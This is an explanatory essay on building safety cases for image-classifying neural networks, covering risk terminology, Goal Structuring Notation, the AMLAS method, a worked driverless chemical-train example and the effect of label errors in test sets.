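# Safety cases for neural networks that classify images

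## What a safety case is and what an image classifier does

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. This definition derives from the UK's Defence Standard 00-56, and Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) call it highly cited in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*. An image classifier is a neural network that assigns an image, or a region of one, to a category such as "person" or "stop sign". Engineers now build image classifiers into vehicles and medical systems whose failures can kill, so someone has to argue that the whole system, including the classifier, is acceptably safe. Existing safety methods suit classifiers poorly because engineers developed them for components that people design from a written specification, whereas a classifier is produced by training.

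Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry. Habli and colleagues date their adoption to 1965, eight years after the fire at Windscale, and connect it with a change in how regulators worked. Regulators had previously written detailed rules and checked compliance. Under the newer approach, the regulator sets a goal, and the developer or operator chooses how to meet it and has to show that the chosen means suffice. The rationale was that the people who build and run a plant know best how to make it safe, and that detailed rules lag behind in fast-changing industries. Later disasters spread the practice to the railways (the King's Cross fire of 1987 and the Clapham accident of 1988), offshore oil and gas (the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988), and high-rise housing (the Grenfell Tower fire of 2017, in which 72 people died). Defence and car manufacturers use safety cases too. Safety standards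 often require a safety case, but not every safety-related field does, as Yan, Foster and colleagues (2026) point out in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases of Control Software for Robots*. A safety case can also become mere paperwork, a danger that the review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft brought to wide attention. Still, setting goals is an appealing way to regulate a technology that arrives before anyone has written detailed rules for it.

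### Harm, hazard and risk

Safety engineers use several everyday words in fixed senses, and "harm" is the broadest of them. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. The US military's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, puts irreversible significant environmental impact in its top severity category, "catastrophic", alongside loss of life (the severity table is reproduced in Rodriguez's *MIL-STD-882E*, 2012). A classifier that checks camera images of a pipeline for leaks can therefore be safety-critical even if nobody lives nearby. But Electropedia's *harm* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, covers persons, property and livestock and leaves out the environment at large, so the author of a safety case has to state which harms the case covers.

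A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to death, injury or environmental damage. For a driverless train, moving towards a person on the track without braking is a hazard. The classifier's failure to report the person is one possible cause of that hazard, but the same failure does no harm while the train is parked in a depot.

Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. ISO/IEC break the probability down into exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. For the train, these would be how often people stray onto the line, how often the train fails to brake for them, and how often they jump clear. The classifier affects only the second factor, which also depends on the brakes and the rest of the software. A classifier's error rate alone therefore doesn't determine the risk.

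Residual risk is the risk that remains after all safety measures. The US Department of Defense dropped its version of the term from MIL-STD-882E. According to Rodriguez, the concept required somebody to accept the risk only once and encouraged people to "close" a hazard and stop looking for further reductions. The newer standard requires somebody to accept the risk for a specified configuration of hardware and software, before each exposure of people or the environment. The term is still in ordinary use elsewhere, but the objection applies fairly strongly to neural networks because developers retrain them. A retrained network is a new configuration, so nobody can assume that the old figure for residual risk still holds.

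ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. They treat "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms and say the acceptable level of residual risk depends on the current values of society. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, sets out a more detailed scheme with three regions of risk in its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. Risks in the top region are unacceptable, and those in the bottom region are broadly acceptable. Risks in between are tolerable only if they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

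Under the ALARP test, a firm must adopt a protective measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes, so the firm may have to adopt a measure even when the cost exceeds the benefit. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* gives two extreme examples: spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, and spending £1 million to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is obviously proportionate. Inspectors settle most cases by comparison with recognised good practice. There may be none for a new technology, and then inspectors have to weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to reduce it from first principles.

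Under the American military rule, by contrast, an acceptable risk is one that the designated authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. Higher risks require a more senior authority, from a program manager for a medium risk to an acquisition executive for a high one. "Acceptably safe" can thus depend on a test of cost or on a senior person's approval. Accidents can still happen in either case, and HSE tells its own staff that some harm will occur even where a risk is ALARP.

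### Claims, argument and evidence

A claim is a statement that the safety case must show to be true. Evidence includes test reports, analyses, proofs and service records. The argument is the reasoning that shows why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers tend to be good at producing evidence, but the argument is the part they are most likely to leave unwritten.

Authors can write the argument as prose, but many draw it as a diagram. The best-known language for this is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York devised in the early 1990s, influenced partly by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's work on how arguments are built. The current definition is the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) from the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association. GSN has six main elements.

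| Element | Shape | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rectangle | A claim, worded as a statement that is either true or false |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | The reasoning that links a goal to the goals beneath it |
| Solution | Circle | A reference to an item of evidence |
| Context | Rounded rectangle | Information that fixes the scope or meaning of a claim |
| Assumption | Oval marked "A" | A statement that the author deliberately leaves unsupported |
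| Justification | Oval marked "J" | The author's reason for a claim or for a strategy |

Lines with solid arrowheads run from a goal to whatever supports it, and lines with hollow arrowheads attach context, assumptions and justifications. The diagram must not contain loops, so that no claim can support itself.

Yan and colleagues describe a small three-level example adapted from the standard literature. The top goal is that a control system is acceptably safe to operate, and context elements beside it define the system and its operating role. The two second-level goals are that the developers have eliminated or sufficiently mitigated all identified hazards, and that they built the software to the right safety integrity level (SIL), a grade of rigour that rises with the danger. The strategy under the first of these is to argue over each identified hazard in turn, so each hazard has its own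 goal on the third level. For hazard H1, the goal is that it no longer exists. Evidence can support this claim directly, so it needs no further splitting. A solution might cite a fault tree for H1, an analysis that traces a hazard back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. A justification gives the reasons for the way the developers apportioned SILs, and an assumption records that they have identified all the hazards.

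If that last assumption is wrong and there is a further hazard that nobody thought of, the top goal can be false even when every goal below it is true. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees*, guidance for people who write safety and environmental cases, warns that reviewers find it harder to spot what an argument omits than to check what it contains, and that a poorly applied diagram can give an unrealistic impression of rigour. SCSC also state that drawing an argument in GSN does not establish that it is true. The drawing does help readers find specific points to question. In SCSC's example goal structure, a reader can see that the primary protection system has SIL 4 and the secondary one SIL 2, and can ask why that is enough.

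The UK Ministry of Defence prefers a top goal that names the operating concept over one that reads only "System X is acceptably safe", and requires a context element that explains that concept. For a system that relies on cameras, much of the later dispute tends to be about this context, such as which roads or tracks the system will be used on, in what weather, and at what time of day.

### How a network learns to classify images

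A digital image is a grid of numbers, usually three for each pixel, which give the strength of red, green and blue. A neural network is a long series of calculations that turns these numbers into one raw score for each category. The calculations use adjustable numbers called weights, often many millions of them. To train the network, developers collect images and people label each one with the correct category. The training software runs an image through the network, measures how far the output is from the label, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many passes over the collection, the outputs mostly match the labels. Developers then test the network on labelled images that they held back, because a network can fit its training images closely and still do badly on new ones.

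A last step usually converts the raw scores $z_i$ into outputs $p_i$ that lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The customary formula is the softmax function:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a network for railway images has three categories (person, animal, signal post) and one image yields raw scores of 5, 2 and 1. Softmax turns these into 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Training usually measures error as $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the softmax value for the correct category. The error is about 0.07 if the label is "person" and about 3.1 if the label is "animal", so training penalizes confident mistakes heavily. But unless the developers weight the two errors differently, training penalizes mistaking a person for a signal post as much as mistaking a signal post for a person when $p$ is the same, even though the first mistake could be deadly.

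The 0.936 can be read as a 94% chance that the object is a person if, among all the images that score about 0.94 for a category, about 94% belong to it. Engineers call such a network calibrated. The formula doesn't guarantee calibration, so they have to check it by counting correct answers on a particular collection of labelled images. The result then holds for images of that kind taken together, but it may fail for a different kind. Because it is an average, the 6% of errors may still consist mostly of people in dark clothing.

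Softmax outputs depend only on the differences between the raw scores, so scores of −5, −8 and −9 produce exactly the same outputs as 5, 2 and 1. Uniformly low raw scores might have hinted that the object resembles nothing in the training images, but softmax discards this information. The outputs must also add up to 1 across the existing categories. If those are person, animal and signal post, a fallen tree's score is divided among the three, and one of them may well get a high score. ETN-SAS's *How do Neural Networks fit into safety-case scenarios?*, a 2021 article from a European research training network on autonomous systems, describes the same problem with traffic signs, where a classifier shown a new type of sign is likely to assign it to an old type with high confidence.

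A miss is a dangerous object or condition that the classifier fails to report, and a false alarm is a report of something that is not there. Developers can reduce misses by lowering the threshold at which the system acts, but this increases false alarms. If a train brakes whenever the score for "person" passes 0.1 instead of 0.5, it will stop for more half-hidden people and also for more shadows. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because it combines the two kinds of error. If 10 images in 10,000 show a person, a program that always answers "clear track" is 99.9% accurate but misses every person. False alarms can also cause harm, since a car that brakes hard for a shadow may be hit from behind, and staff who hear too many alarms may switch the system off.

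Classification in the narrow sense assigns one category to a whole image, which is seldom enough for a machine that moves. An object detector outputs a set of boxes, each with a position, a category and a score. A segmentation network assigns a category to every pixel. Both include classification as a step, applied to regions or pixels, but they can also fail in other ways. When a detector draws no box around a person, it outputs no score for that person, so the rest of the system has no low score to treat as a warning. A segmentation network can label 99% of the pixels correctly and still miss a distant person. A system's perception component, which turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings, may contain several such networks along with ordinary code that tracks objects from one image to the next.

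### The missing specification

For ordinary safety software, engineers write a specification of what the software must do, trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and test or prove that the code complies. Yan and colleagues take requirements for the control software of several machines, including a high-voltage controller that could cause a fire, and rewrite them in a restricted form of English. Templates turn the sentences into logical formulas, and verification tools determine whether a model of the software satisfies each formula. If the model changes but the requirements stay the same, the tools can automatically produce new evidence for the safety case.

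All of this depends on writing the requirement in terms that the software handles. "If the temperature exceeds the limit, disconnect the supply within two seconds" is easy to specify because temperature, limit and supply all correspond to variables. "If there is a person on the track, report it" is much harder, because no input variable stands for a person. A two-megapixel colour camera produces six million numbers per image, and a specification would have to state which combinations of them show a person, whether standing, lying down, carrying an umbrella or half hidden by a signal post in the rain. Nobody can write that condition, which is why developers use a neural network instead of programming it directly.

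The labelled images are a poor substitute for a specification because they give the right answer only for the images in the collection, and only if the labels are correct. Two networks can agree on the whole collection and differ on the next image from the camera. Engineers also cannot trace each requirement to a part of the network. They can verify by ordinary means that the program multiplies and adds correctly, but the behaviour that matters depends on the weights, which no person chose, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement about people in the rain. Newer kinds of network have the same problem. Habli and colleagues mention work on putting vision language models, which handle both images and text, into self-driving vehicles, and these models also learn from examples.

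People can get a driving licence without being able to specify what a person looks like, but the examiner who tests them can assume a lot about human eyesight, including how it tends to fail. We have no comparable experience with a newly trained network, and its mistakes need not resemble human ones.

Engineers can still set requirements for a classifier. They can require that it miss no more than a stated fraction of people at a stated distance, or that its output stay the same when an image becomes slightly darker. The first requirement is about frequencies, so checking it takes statistics. The second is exact enough for a mathematical proof, but a network could satisfy it by labelling everything a signal post. The UK Ministry of Defence generally ranks formal proof and repeatable measurement as the strongest kinds of argument, followed by statistical estimates with a confidence level,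 independent review, and indirect grounds such as the competence of the staff. Engineers can't prove that a classifier reports the people in front of it, so they have to rely on statistics and the kinds of argument ranked below them.

Statistics from a finite collection of images are only as good as the match between that collection and what the camera captures in service. Safety engineers describe this match with three terms. The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the developers intend the system to work, such as places, speeds, weather and light. Distribution shift is a difference between the images the system receives in use and those the developers used for training and testing; a new camera or the first snow of the winter can cause one. An out-of-distribution input is an image unlike those in the training collection, including an image of an object that belongs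 to no known category. Distribution shift and out-of-distribution inputs can both occur inside the operational design domain. For example, the system may encounter a mattress on an approved stretch of track, on a clear afternoon and at the permitted speed, even though no training image contained one.

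## How the argument runs from a hazard to the classifier

A safety case for a classifier starts from a possible accident, such as a train hitting a mattress on the track, and works back to the network. Safety engineers identify the hazards of the whole system and decide how often each can be allowed to occur. They work out how the classifier could contribute to each hazard and set a limit on that contribution. Developers then translate the limit into requirements that they can check on images, and collect evidence that the network meets them.

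Habli and colleagues describe this argument for a satellite whose onboard network looks for wildfires and alerts the ground. One hazard is that the emergency services miss a fire, which can happen when the network fails to detect it. The alert service must therefore identify 95% of the active wildfires that the instrument captures in the area of interest, place each within 200 metres of its true location, and inform the emergency services within three hours of the fire's start. The other hazard is that crews go to a fire that doesn't exist and are unavailable for a real one. The limit on false alerts is the existing service's average of 52 a month. If there is no existing service to compare against, engineers can calculate a limit from a tolerable rate of accidents.

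### A worked example: the chemical train

This example and all its figures are invented. A driverless freight train carries chemicals. A classifier examines images from a forward-facing camera, and the train brakes when the classifier reports an obstacle. The hazard is that the train moves towards an obstacle without braking. The train may kill a person on the track, or it may hit a lorry on a level crossing, derail and spill its chemicals, which can kill people nearby and poison a river.

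Suppose that the tolerable rate of collisions from misses is $10^{-7}$ per hour of running, or one in ten million hours, and that the train meets an obstacle $10^{-3}$ times per hour, or once in a thousand hours. If $p$ is the probability that the classifier misses the obstacle in an encounter, then

$$10^{-3} \times p \le 10^{-7}, \quad \text{so} \quad p \le 10^{-4}.$$

The classifier may miss at most one obstacle in 10,000 encounters. A fleet of 100 such trains, each running 5,000 hours a year, would have 500 encounters a year. At the maximum allowed miss rate, the fleet would average one collision from a miss every 20 years.

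The calculation treats every miss as a collision, which is cautious because some people will jump clear. It covers only misses, so brake failures need a separate limit. It also counts encounters, not images, so a miss means that the classifier fails to report the obstacle in time for the train to stop. The limit depends on the encounter rate as much as on the tolerable rate. If the railway moves the train to a suburban line where obstacles are ten times as common, the limit falls to $10^{-5}$. The same network, if it only just met the old limit, would then cause collisions at ten times the tolerable rate.

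A second safeguard relaxes the limit. Suppose the train also has a radar that can apply the brakes on its own, and that the radar fails in one of every 100 encounters in which the classifier misses the obstacle. A collision now requires both to fail:

$$10^{-3} \times p \times 10^{-2} \le 10^{-7}, \quad \text{so} \quad p \le 10^{-2}.$$

One miss in 100 encounters is a much easier target than one in 10,000. But the radar's failure rate has to come from the encounters that the classifier misses, because both may miss some of the same obstacles. If the radar fails in half of those encounters, the classifier's limit is only $2 \times 10^{-4}$. The later section on second channels covers how engineers can establish the radar's failure rate, and the next section covers how many test encounters a target of $10^{-4}$ needs.

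### The six stages of AMLAS

Researchers at the University of York developed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for building the part of the argument about the trained component. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. Each stage ends with an argument pattern, which is a GSN diagram with blanks for the details of a particular system. The method mainly covers networks that developers train on labelled examples before putting them into service. The peer-reviewed version, *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2025), uses an object detector for driving as a worked example and reports uses of the method in healthcare, automotive and aerospace.

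| Stage | Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component satisfies the system safety requirements allocated to it, in the defined environment | Descriptions of the system, its environment and the component, which fix what the later evidence must support |
| 2. Safety requirements | The requirements on the network are a valid translation of the allocated ones, and the network satisfies them | Expert review or simulation for the translation |
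| 3. Data | The data for development and verification are sufficient | Justified data requirements, a log of how the team produced the data, and checks on the result |
| 4. Learning | The development of the network is sufficient | Development log and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The network meets each safety requirement on inputs that were absent from development | Independent tests, mathematical proofs, or both |
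| 6. Deployment | The component still meets its requirements inside the system and throughout its operation | Tests of the whole system in realistic scenarios, and a log of erroneous outputs |

The team may have to repeat stages, because a failure in verification can send it back to the data or even to the requirements. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), one of the completed cases discussed in a later section, reports that the full process yields 34 items.

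**Scoping.** The tolerable risk is an input to AMLAS. Hawkins and colleagues expect safety engineers to derive it from a comparable system, existing standards, or the views of people who know the setting. The pattern also contains an explicit assumption that the requirements allocated to the component are correct, which the safety case for the whole system must support. For the chemical train, the AMLAS argument justifies neither the $10^{-7}$ nor the $10^{-3}$. If the encounter rate is wrong, the train can be too dangerous even when every claim about the network is true.

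**Safety requirements.** The allocated requirement doesn't refer to neural networks, so developers have to restate it in terms of the network's output. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car 50 metres from a crossing must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. One restated requirement is that every box the network draws be at most 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain the whole pedestrian. Another is that the network identify the presence of any person in a defined area with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and a third is that it do so whatever the person's pose. These figures are only illustrations, and an accuracy of 0.93 allows far more errors than one miss in 10,000.

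The translation can go wrong. For the train, someone has to decide whether a plastic sheet counts as an obstacle, and how small a branch must be for the classifier to ignore it. Before training any network, developers can check the requirements by simulating a component that meets them exactly and seeing whether the system around it stays safe.

The data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. To be relevant for the train, images would need, among other things, to be taken from the height where the railway will mount the camera. Completeness soon becomes unmanageable: a system that distinguishes 43 road signs at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction has 16,856 combinations to cover. Accuracy depends on the labels. In an eye-disease study that Hawkins and colleagues cite, the same network's errors fell by 30% when three specialists settled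 the labels by adjudication instead of majority vote. Their example of poor balance is a kidney-failure model that hospitals would use for both sexes, although 93.6% of its training data came from male patients.

The team produces three separate sets: one for development, one for internal testing, and one for verification, which the developers never see. The people who collect the verification set look for realistic ways to make the network fail. This helps expose faults, but it makes the set a poor sample of ordinary service, so its miss rate doesn't estimate $p$ for the train. The $10^{-4}$ claim needs another set of encounters that represents ordinary service on the line.

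**Learning.** Developers usually train many candidate networks and choose one, and they must record the reason in the log. Hawkins and colleagues imagine five candidates that all exceed the minimum accuracy for every category, with each most accurate on a different category. The choice then depends on which errors are most dangerous where the network will be used.

A hazard can also lead developers to change how a program is trained. Habli and colleagues describe a program that recommends treatment for sepsis, where a sudden change in the dose of a blood-pressure drug can seriously harm the patient. The original program recommended a large change in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians treating the same patients. The developers added a term to the training objective that penalizes large dose changes, altered one of the inputs, and retrained the program, and the figure fell to 8%.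 A reader can trace the connection from the hazard to the penalty term. However, the new rate is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, and agreement with clinicians is only indirect evidence of safety.

**Verification.** Each safety requirement needs at least one test or proof, and the people who verify the network must be sufficiently independent of those who built it. The pattern includes two difficult claims without further guidance. For tests, the claim is that the test platform sufficiently represents the operational one. For proofs, it is that the mathematical model behaves like the real network and that its assumptions about the environment hold.

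**Deployment.** The system has to tolerate the errors that testing led the team to expect, and monitor whether assumptions made in the earlier stages, such as daylight, still hold. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector that cannot reach its required 80% accuracy on every frame, so the car uses the majority result from several consecutive frames. If the detector were right on 80% of frames and its errors were independent, a majority of five would be right about 94% of the time. But the errors are probably not independent, because consecutive frames show the same person in the same dark coat, and whatever causes an error in one frame is likely to cause one in the next. The train's engineers therefore can't calculate $p$ from an error rate per image, and have to measure it over whole encounters.

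### One claim and six points of doubt

AMLAS grew out of a simpler pattern in *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems* (Picardi, Paterson and colleagues, 2020). The pattern has a single top claim, that the network satisfies its safety requirements in the defined operating context, and the verification results support it directly. The claim has five context elements: the operating environment, the safety requirements, the network, the development data and the test data.

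Each of these five elements and the verification results carries a black square, called an assurance claim point. The square means that a separate argument justifies confidence in the item. That argument lists the properties the item should have, the activities that produced them, and the evidence. In one example, earlier systems had failed on pedestrians pushing bicycles, so the developers need enough training images of such people. The evidence is an analysis showing that the group isn't under-represented. Without the squares, a reader could see a good test result without asking where the test images came from.

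Picardi and colleagues stress that the claim is about safety requirements and not directly about the network's performance. One reason, shown in the previous section, is that a high overall accuracy can hide misses. Another is that some errors within a single category are more dangerous than others. Hawkins and colleagues point out that reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is worse than reading it as 30. The acceptable miss rate also depends on the rest of the system. A network that misses one obstacle in 1,000 would be acceptable on the chemical train with the good radar but unacceptable without it, even though its accuracy is the same.

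The words "in the defined operating context" also limit the claim. If the engineers collected their evidence in clear weather, the claim doesn't cover fog, and the train needs another way to stay safe in it. Picardi and colleagues therefore place their pattern inside a larger argument, which also includes claims that the developers have integrated the network properly, that someone monitors it in operation, and that later updates won't make its contribution to the system's safety unacceptable.

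### Whether the measures are enough

A developer can complete every stage of AMLAS and still not know whether the classifier misses one obstacle in 10,000 or one in 100. Hawkins and colleagues repeatedly require a justification that the data, tests and scenarios are sufficient, but whoever writes the safety case has to supply it. Some of the evidence they suggest has no obvious relation to the miss rate. For example, a test tool may record which of the network's internal units respond to the test images, but knowing that 90% of them responded doesn't let a developer calculate how many obstacles the classifier will miss. A safety case can instead list the known weaknesses of neural networks with a countermeasure for each, but it can't show that the list is complete.

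The fault is partly one of logic. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that an argument is valid if the truth of its premises guarantees the truth of its conclusion. "We balanced the data, tested the network and installed a monitor, so it misses at most one obstacle in 10,000" is invalid by this standard. An author can repair it by adding the premise that these measures together keep misses within that limit. The added premise does not make the argument stronger, but it makes it much easier for reviewers to see where to look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt a claim or a step in the argument.

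Burton, Gauerhof and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Arguments for Evidence of Performance in Machine Learning*, express the missing premise as a formula. They start from the reasons why a network performs worse in service than in tests. Critical situations may be too rare or too dangerous to appear often in the training data, tiny changes to an image can alter the output completely, and the lens or image filter on the vehicle may differ from the one used in training. They then treat the requirement as a contract. If an input satisfies certain assumptions $A$, the network's output must satisfy a guarantee $G$. Let $E(s)$ be the score on a sample of tests $s$ that satisfies the same assumptions, and $T$ the score that the developers aim for. In slightly simplified form, the premise is

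$$E(s) > T \;\Rightarrow\; \Pr(G \mid A) > c.$$

For the chemical train, $A$ would cover the permitted line, light, weather and speed, $G$ would be that the classifier reports the obstacle in time, and $c$ would be 0.9999. Whoever writes the safety case has to justify the arrow with evidence that the sample can expose the relevant faults, that it represents the inputs met in service, that the score correlates with real performance, and that the result extends to the whole range of inputs even when some causes of failure are unknown.

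Ordinary test sets do only part of this, and Burton and colleagues ran an experiment to show why. They trained a network on CityPersons, a set of street images with pedestrians marked, and looked for feature maps (grids of internal values) that respond to the lower half of a pedestrian. They then masked the lower half of the detected pedestrians and compared the responses on 383 test images from Munich. The ten feature maps they list responded in 80–85% of cases before masking and in 5–25% afterwards. The network evidently relied on legs, which pushchairs and street furniture often hide, and a count of missed pedestrians would not have revealed why it missed them. However, the experiment measured internal responses, and in the published example the network still found a woman whose lower half was masked. Testers can learn from the experiment where to look for failures, but little about how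 many there are. Burton and colleagues conclude that every evaluation technique has limits and that a combination may be convincing, which leaves open how much any given combination proves.

*Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) recommends translating the loosely worded claims of a safety argument into logical formulas. Doing so uncovered hidden assumptions and led to new performance measures tied directly to safety goals, as well as an extra processing step to improve results on those measures. On the chemical train, the claim "the classifier detects the obstacle" hides the assumption that it places the obstacle on the right track. If a lorry is on the train's track but the classifier places it on the neighbouring one, the train won't brake, although an ordinary test might count the detection as successful. The paper also warns against attaching numbers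 to an argument whose logic is unsound, though making the logic sound doesn't provide those numbers.

The safety case can split its claim about the classifier in two so that it treats the numbers separately. The first claim is that misses stay below $10^{-4}$ per encounter, with a stated statistical confidence, and the second is that the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). Only tests on fresh, representative encounters support the numerical claim. Balanced data, careful training and failure analysis support the ALARP claim, and developers can stop adding such measures once further effort brings hardly any improvement. The safety case needs both claims because the best network that developers can reasonably build may still miss one obstacle in 200, and a network that meets the target may still have a fault that a week's work would remove.

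This split seems to me the most useful reply, because the safety measures no longer have to prove a number that they can't. It does rely heavily on the tests, and on the assumption that the line stays as it was when the engineers sampled it. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) adds that statistical arguments need an account of how a network's weaknesses arise and how they lead to system failures. It also says that researchers who propose a safety method should demonstrate that it reduces the overall rate of safety-related failures. Even then, it says, the safety case will go through repeated revision until experts reach a qualitative consensus, so what is sufficient remains partly a matter of judgement.

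### Beyond the single classifier

In York's BIG argument (Balanced, Integrated and Grounded), Habli and colleagues extend the structure above and beside AMLAS by linking four kinds of argument. AMLAS provides the one for a model with a specific purpose. The argument for the whole system sits above it and has to show that the system stays sufficiently safe both inside and outside its defined operating context. For the chemical train, the engineers would use this system-level argument to explain what happens in fog.

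The top-level argument is ethical. Its main claim is that benefits, tolerable residual risks and constraints on people's autonomy are distributed equitably across everyone affected. A target of $10^{-7}$ per hour does not measure who bears the risk. One supporting claim rules out unacceptable combinations of roles, such as a group that bears risk and gets no benefit. People who live beside the railway could be such a group, since a spill would poison their river while the profits go elsewhere.

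The fourth argument covers general-purpose models, which developers build without a particular final system in mind. It has an optional link to the AMLAS part, because developers often adapt a general model to a specific task. If the train's classifier began as a large vision model from an outside supplier, its safety case might need both arguments. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that arguments for general-purpose models are at an early stage and have yet to receive independent scrutiny, and call for case studies on real systems.

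*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) pays more attention to change. Lee and colleagues, most of them at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, reviewed 112 studies to classify the claims, arguments and evidence that safety cases use. They built reusable templates from these, along with patterns for recurring problems such as frequent updates and the lack of a reliable right answer to test against. One pattern is to argue by comparison, for instance that a system is no worse than the one it replaces. Lee and colleagues note that these baselines are often human or automated systems that nobody formally certified. A railway could compare its classifier with human drivers in this way, but it would first have to find out how many obstacles drivers miss.

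Their main targets are generative systems and AI agents, and their worked case is a government system for evaluating tenders, so they have not yet shown that the templates work for a safety-critical camera. Some of the problems they describe are also less serious for the train. For example, outside suppliers may change a model without notice, but a railway can freeze the weights of its own classifier. The railway will probably want to retrain the network after the first bad winter, though, and their proposal to connect each claim to current measurements would help it see which parts of the case need new evidence. The tolerable collision rate could stay the same, as could the encounter rate if the line hadn't changed, but the railway would need to review the claims about data, learning, verification and deployment.

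## Test data and statistical evidence

To support the claim that the network meets the chemical train's limit of one miss in 10,000 encounters, developers have to run it on fresh, representative encounters with known correct answers and count the misses.

### What a test set has to be

AMLAS requires data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, but a balanced test set can give the wrong miss rate. Suppose a network misses one obstacle in 100 at night and one in 10,000 by day. On a test set with equal numbers of night and day encounters, its miss rate is about 0.5%. If only a tenth of the encounters on the line happen at night, the rate in service is

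$$0.1 \times 0.01 + 0.9 \times 0.0001 = 0.00109,$$

or about 0.11%. The weights 0.1 and 0.9 are a very simple operational profile, which is a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use. Testers can keep the balanced set, which contains enough night encounters to measure the night rate properly, and apply the weights afterwards. But they need to know the weights, and a railway may have no reliable record of how often people stray onto its tracks after dark.

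The errors that matter can also change during a single journey. *Challenges in Using Neural Networks in Safety-Critical Applications*, a 2020 paper by Forsberg, Lindén and colleagues from Mälardalen University and the aircraft maker Saab, describes a camera system that guides an aircraft to a runway. When the aircraft is far away, the worst error is to mistake a motorway for the runway. When it is close, the worst error is to miss debris or a vehicle on the runway, and mistaking a fire truck for a car hardly matters. A single score for the whole landing approach would mix these errors together.

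Forsberg and colleagues also want the test set prepared independently of the other data. One reason is that developers who try many networks on the same test set will eventually find one that does well by luck. If 20 networks are all slightly too dangerous, and each independently has a 5% chance of passing anyway, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Test data can also leak into training, less obviously, when developers divide a video at random into training and test images. Neighbouring frames are almost identical, so the network has in effect been trained on the test images. To avoid this, developers have to put each journey entirely in one set, and preferably each location and season too.

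### Wrong and missing labels

Researchers usually compare networks on public test sets, which often contain wrong labels. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten of these sets. Their software used a trained network's predictions to flag suspicious labels, and five paid workers looked at each flagged image. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it. The error rate was 0.15% in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 0.54% in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. In ImageNet, the best-known collection, 2,916 of the 50,000 validation images (5.83%) had wrong labels. These figures are lower bounds because the workers checked only the flagged images.

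A more thorough check of ImageNet found about twice as many errors. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (2026), Volkov, Kisel and colleagues asked trained annotators to relabel all 50,000 images from scratch, with suggestions from several models. About 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the images showed objects from more than one category, and 3.8% showed nothing from the 1,000 categories. The team had planned to settle its guidelines in advance but had to keep revising them, for instance to decide whether a toy gun counts as a gun. The new labels, which accept any of several correct answers, raised the measured accuracy of GPT-5.4 by 5.1 percentage points but raised that of EVA-02, a specialised image network, by only 0.05. Label errors can therefore distort comparisons between networks as well as individual scores.

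Even MNIST's label error rate is 15 times the miss rate allowed on the chemical train. With the same label error rate, a test set of 30,000 encounters would have about 45 wrong labels, while a network exactly at the allowed miss rate would miss about three obstacles.

The most common error in data for object detectors may be an object that nobody marked with a box. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports 1,819 missing boxes and only 23 wrong categories in the validation images of Pascal VOC, a widely used set of photographs. Missing boxes are especially harmful to a safety case because if the annotators and the network both overlook a person, the test records no miss.

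Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, measured label errors in KITTI, a set of street images taken from a car. Several people searched each image for pedestrians, and at least 11 people then answered each simple question about every box, such as whether it showed a real human. The 1,497 images had 896 original pedestrian labels. Under strict counting rules, 97 pedestrians had no box and 109 had a badly placed one, an error rate of about 18%. Under looser rules, which include tiny and doubtful figures, the rate was 49%.

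Penquitt and colleagues also tried software that looks for label errors by comparing the labels with a detector's output. The software missed up to 66% of the errors, mainly because the detectors never proposed a box for the unlabelled people. So the people who remain unlabelled after such a search are likely to be the hardest to detect, and a miss rate that leaves them out will be too low. A cheaper form of relabelling, in which annotators answered only "Is the object a pedestrian?", introduced more errors than it removed.

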